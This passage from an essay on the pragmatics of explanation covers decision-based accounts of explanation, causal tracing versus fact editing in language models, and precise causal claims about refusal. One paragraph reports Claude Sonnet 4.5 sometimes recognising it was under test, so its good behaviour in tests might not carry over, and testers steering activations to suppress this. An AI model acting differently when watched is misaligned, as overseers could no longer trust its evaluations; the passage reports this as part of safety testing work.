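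|---|---|---|---|
| Only the thatch matters | true | false | −1 |
| Only the drought matters | false | true | 1 |
| Both are needed | true | true | −1 |
| Either is enough | true | true | −1 |

Alice knows that both were needed, but she mentions only one cause. The model works out which one as follows:

1. When Bob hears a statement, he rules out the structure in which it is false and keeps the other three equally probable.
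2. He calculates the expected value E of keeping his roof. This is −1 if Alice cites the thatch, and (1 − 1 − 1)/3 = −1/3 if she cites the drought.
3. He tends to choose the better option but sometimes makes mistakes. The probability that he replaces the roof is 1/(1 + e^(βE)), where a higher β means fewer mistakes. With β = 1, it is 0.73 after "thatch" and 0.58 after "drought".
4. Alice knows that keeping the roof would really cost him 1. His expected result is therefore −0.27 if she cites the thatch and −0.42 if she cites the drought, so she cites the thatch.

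The two statements are equally informative about the fire, since each rules out one of four structures, but they are not equally useful to Bob. If Alice said nothing, his expected result would be −0.38, so the true statement about the drought would leave him slightly worse off than no explanation. These differences depend on Bob's mistakes, because if he always chose the option with the higher expected value, he would replace the roof whatever Alice said.

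If Bob were instead deciding whether to move away from a drought-prone region, Alice would do better to cite the drought. But different aims can call for the same statement. Harding and colleagues also consider a case in which Bob wants his house to burn down for the insurance money, and Alice should still tell him about the thatch.

Bob's decision does not affect which statements are true. The fire needed both the drought and the thatch, so Alice can truthfully cite either one. If only the thatch had mattered, "because of the drought" would have been false even if Bob had been thinking of moving.

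Harding and colleagues treat an older example in the same way. After a fatal road accident, a doctor cites haemorrhage, a barrister the driver's negligence, a carriage-builder a faulty brake and a town planner the tall shrubbery at the bend. Van Fraassen took this to show that the explanatory relation itself changes with context. Harding and colleagues prefer a simpler reading, in which all four people cite parts of one causal model. Which part is relevant depends on the listener's decision, not the speaker's profession. If the doctor had witnessed the crash and a court asked her whether the driver was distracted, describing the injuries would not help.

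A listener can also learn from what the speaker leaves out. Suppose Bob forgot Charlie's birthday last week, and today he arrives late to meet Charlie and finds him annoyed. Bob already knows that his lateness is one cause. If Alice tells him Charlie is annoyed "because you were late", Bob can infer that the forgotten birthday did not matter, since she would otherwise have mentioned it. Readers of interpretability papers may reason the same way. If a paper reports a circuit of A and B in the toy network, they may infer that C is irrelevant, although C could replace B.

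When Alice does not know what Bob has to decide, the model assumes he has a general aim. He picks one variable to change and scores a point if the change would alter the outcome. The variable's score is the average over possible circumstances, weighted by their probability. Suppose a fire needs both thatch and drought, and thatch is present 10% of the time and drought 90%. Thatch scores 0.9, because changing it matters whenever there is a drought, and drought scores only 0.1. This agrees with the finding that people cite the rarer cause when an effect needs both.

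Harding and colleagues measure how good an explanation is by how much it improves the listener's decisions, so even for a fixed outcome and contrast, the best explanation can differ between listeners. Their account is strongly pragmatic about which true statement is best to make, but not about which statements are true. The measure is hard to apply to basic research. Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard acknowledge in a shorter version of the paper, *Toward a Formal Pragmatics of Explanation*, that scientists often ask why something happens without facing a particular decision, and that the account needs more work to cover such cases.

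### Where a fact is and where to edit it

If explanations served only to guide control, we might expect a good explanation and a good set of instructions to contain the same information. Imbert (2013), in *Relevance, Not Invariance, Explanatoriness, Not Manipulability*, argues that they can differ. Kepler's second law states that a line from the sun to a planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times. Let r be the planet's position relative to the sun, p its momentum and F the force on it, and define the angular momentum L as r × p. Then

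area swept per second = |L| / (2 × mass)

rate of change of L = r × F

Gravity pulls a planet along the line to the sun, so the torque r × F is zero, the angular momentum L stays constant, and the line sweeps out equal areas in equal times. The strength of the pull does not matter, because the areas would still be equal if gravity were twice as strong or its strength changed over time.

A fuller explanation that includes Newton's quantitative law of motion also shows how the areas would change if a sideways force acted on the planet, which would help someone who wanted to alter the areas. Woodward tends to count explanations as deeper when they cover more such changes. Imbert replies that the extra information does not help explain why the areas are equal, so an explanation can be worse even though it is more useful for control.

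A similar gap appears in attempts to change what language models state as fact. Causal tracing, which Kevin Meng, David Bau and colleagues introduced in 2022, is a common method of finding where a model stores a fact. In this form of denoising, researchers use random noise to scramble the name in a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", then restore the original activations at one place in the network and measure how much of the probability of "Seattle" comes back. Meng and colleagues found large effects in the middle MLP layers and took this as a reason to edit the weights there.

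In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Peter Hase, Mohit Bansal and colleagues tested whether tracing shows which layer to edit. They used GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, and facts that it already answered correctly. For each fact, they measured the tracing effect at various layers, then edited the model at those layers to make it give a new, false answer. They scored each edit by how much it raised the probability of the new answer, as a share of the largest possible rise.

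With Meng and colleagues' own editing method, the choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success. The tracing effect alone explained 1.6%, and adding it to the choice of layer raised the total only to 94.8%. Some layers were therefore much better to edit than others, but tracing a particular fact barely helped to find them.

Hase and colleagues also tried editing tasks that were closer to what tracing measures. In one, the name stayed scrambled and the edit had to make the model give the true answer anyway. The tracing effect was most useful here, but it explained only about three percentage points more of the variation than the choice of layer did.

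The result is surprising only if the question of where the fact is stored has one answer for every purpose. Tracing changes activations, starting from a prompt with a scrambled name, and measures the recovery of the true answer, whereas editing changes weights and measures the rise in a false answer's probability on a normal prompt. A component can matter for one and not the other, just as K in the toy network matters under zero ablation but not under noising.

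In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025), Zihao Wang and Victor Veitch searched for the best possible edit at each set of locations in a model. They found that edits at random locations could work as well as retraining the whole model. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence about where the model normally produces the behavior being edited.

Phillip Guo, Aaquib Syed and colleagues found in *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) that localisation can help when researchers use it to answer a more suitable question. They compared editing components chosen mainly for their effect on the output with editing components that look up the facts about a subject. Edits to the lookup components held up better when questions were asked in a different format, and the model was less likely to relearn the old fact. Guo and colleagues wanted robust edits, while Hase and colleagues had measured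 whether the new answer became more probable. The best place to edit can depend on the aim, but each aim can be stated as a measurable outcome, and experiments then determine which place is best for it.

### Useful proxies and exact quantities

In December 2025, Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that researchers should judge their work mainly by its usefulness. They had become less optimistic about reverse-engineering whole networks, so they recommended choosing a goal that matters for the safety of advanced AI, finding a measurable task on which success would be evidence of progress, and trying simple methods first.

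One of their examples came from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model sometimes recognised that it was being tested, so good behaviour in a test might not carry over to ordinary use. The testers added a vector to the model's activations to suppress this recognition and checked whether its behaviour got worse. For this purpose, they needed a vector that reliably suppressed the recognition, but not a full account of how the model recognises tests.

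This is pragmatism about which research is worth doing, and it does not imply strong pragmatism about relevance. Whether a vector suppresses the model's recognition of tests does not depend on why anyone wants to suppress it.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, object that success on a substitute task is informative only if it carries over to the real goal. It carries over if the method has picked out something in the network that also matters outside the test. They mention edits that fail when someone rephrases the question and classifiers that fail on new kinds of text. The pragmatic answer would be to also test on rephrased questions and new text. This catches failures researchers think to test for, but it doesn't show which untested conditions would cause other failures.

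Joshi and colleagues therefore ask researchers to state three things when they make a causal claim: the estimand, which is the exact quantity that would answer their question; the class of interventions that the claim covers; and the equivalence class, which is the set of hypotheses that fit the available evidence equally well. Their example is refusal, where a model declines a harmful request. They divide questions about it into three levels, following Judea Pearl:

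| Question | What a positive result shows | What it does not show |
|---|---|---|
| Do certain activations go with refusal? | Researchers can predict refusal from this layer | That the layer computes refusal |
| Does changing the activations change how often the model refuses? | Intervening here changes refusal under the tested conditions | That this is the only mechanism, or that it works against new attacks |
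| On a particular prompt where the model complied, which change would have made it refuse? | This change would have produced a refusal in that run | That the same change works on other prompts |

For the question in the middle row, the estimand compares two probabilities:

P(refusal | do(h = h′)) − P(refusal)

where h is the activation at a chosen layer and h′ the value that replaces it. The quantity is incomplete until researchers also state which prompts they average over. Two teams that both claim to have found "the refusal direction" may have estimated this quantity for different layers, replacement values or prompts.

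Which row a researcher needs depends on their purpose. A company that only wants to flag conversations in which the model is about to refuse can use a classifier. If the company wants to make the model refuse more often, it needs to know the effects of interventions. An investigator who wants to know what would have stopped one harmful answer has to ask about that particular run.

Joshi and colleagues regard questions about single cases as exceptionally difficult to answer. This is true in medicine, where nobody can both treat and not treat the same patient on the same occasion. In a network, however, a researcher can easily check the effect of a specified change by running the same prompt again with one activation changed and any random choices held fixed. It is harder to find a suitable change among the many possible ones, or to describe it in terms of a concept such as harmfulness.

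In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, Joshi and colleagues found that about half could be read as claiming more than the evidence supported. For example, some papers reported a patching result and then called the components "the circuit". The study classified common verbs and phrases by how strong a claim they usually suggest, so some of the apparent overclaiming may only reflect how the field uses these words.

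Joshi and colleagues let the required precision depend on the project, so the equivalence class can be wider for some purposes than for others. Sorting inputs into two classes may require knowing a model's internal variables only up to a linear change of coordinates. Steering may require knowing only the subspace that contains a concept, not the individual directions within it. Editing a single fact may require separating that fact from its neighbours. In the earlier example with two neurons, where m = n₁ + n₂, someone who only wants to raise m can push along the sum of the two neurons without knowing what each does, but changing n₁ while leaving n₂ alone requires telling them apart.
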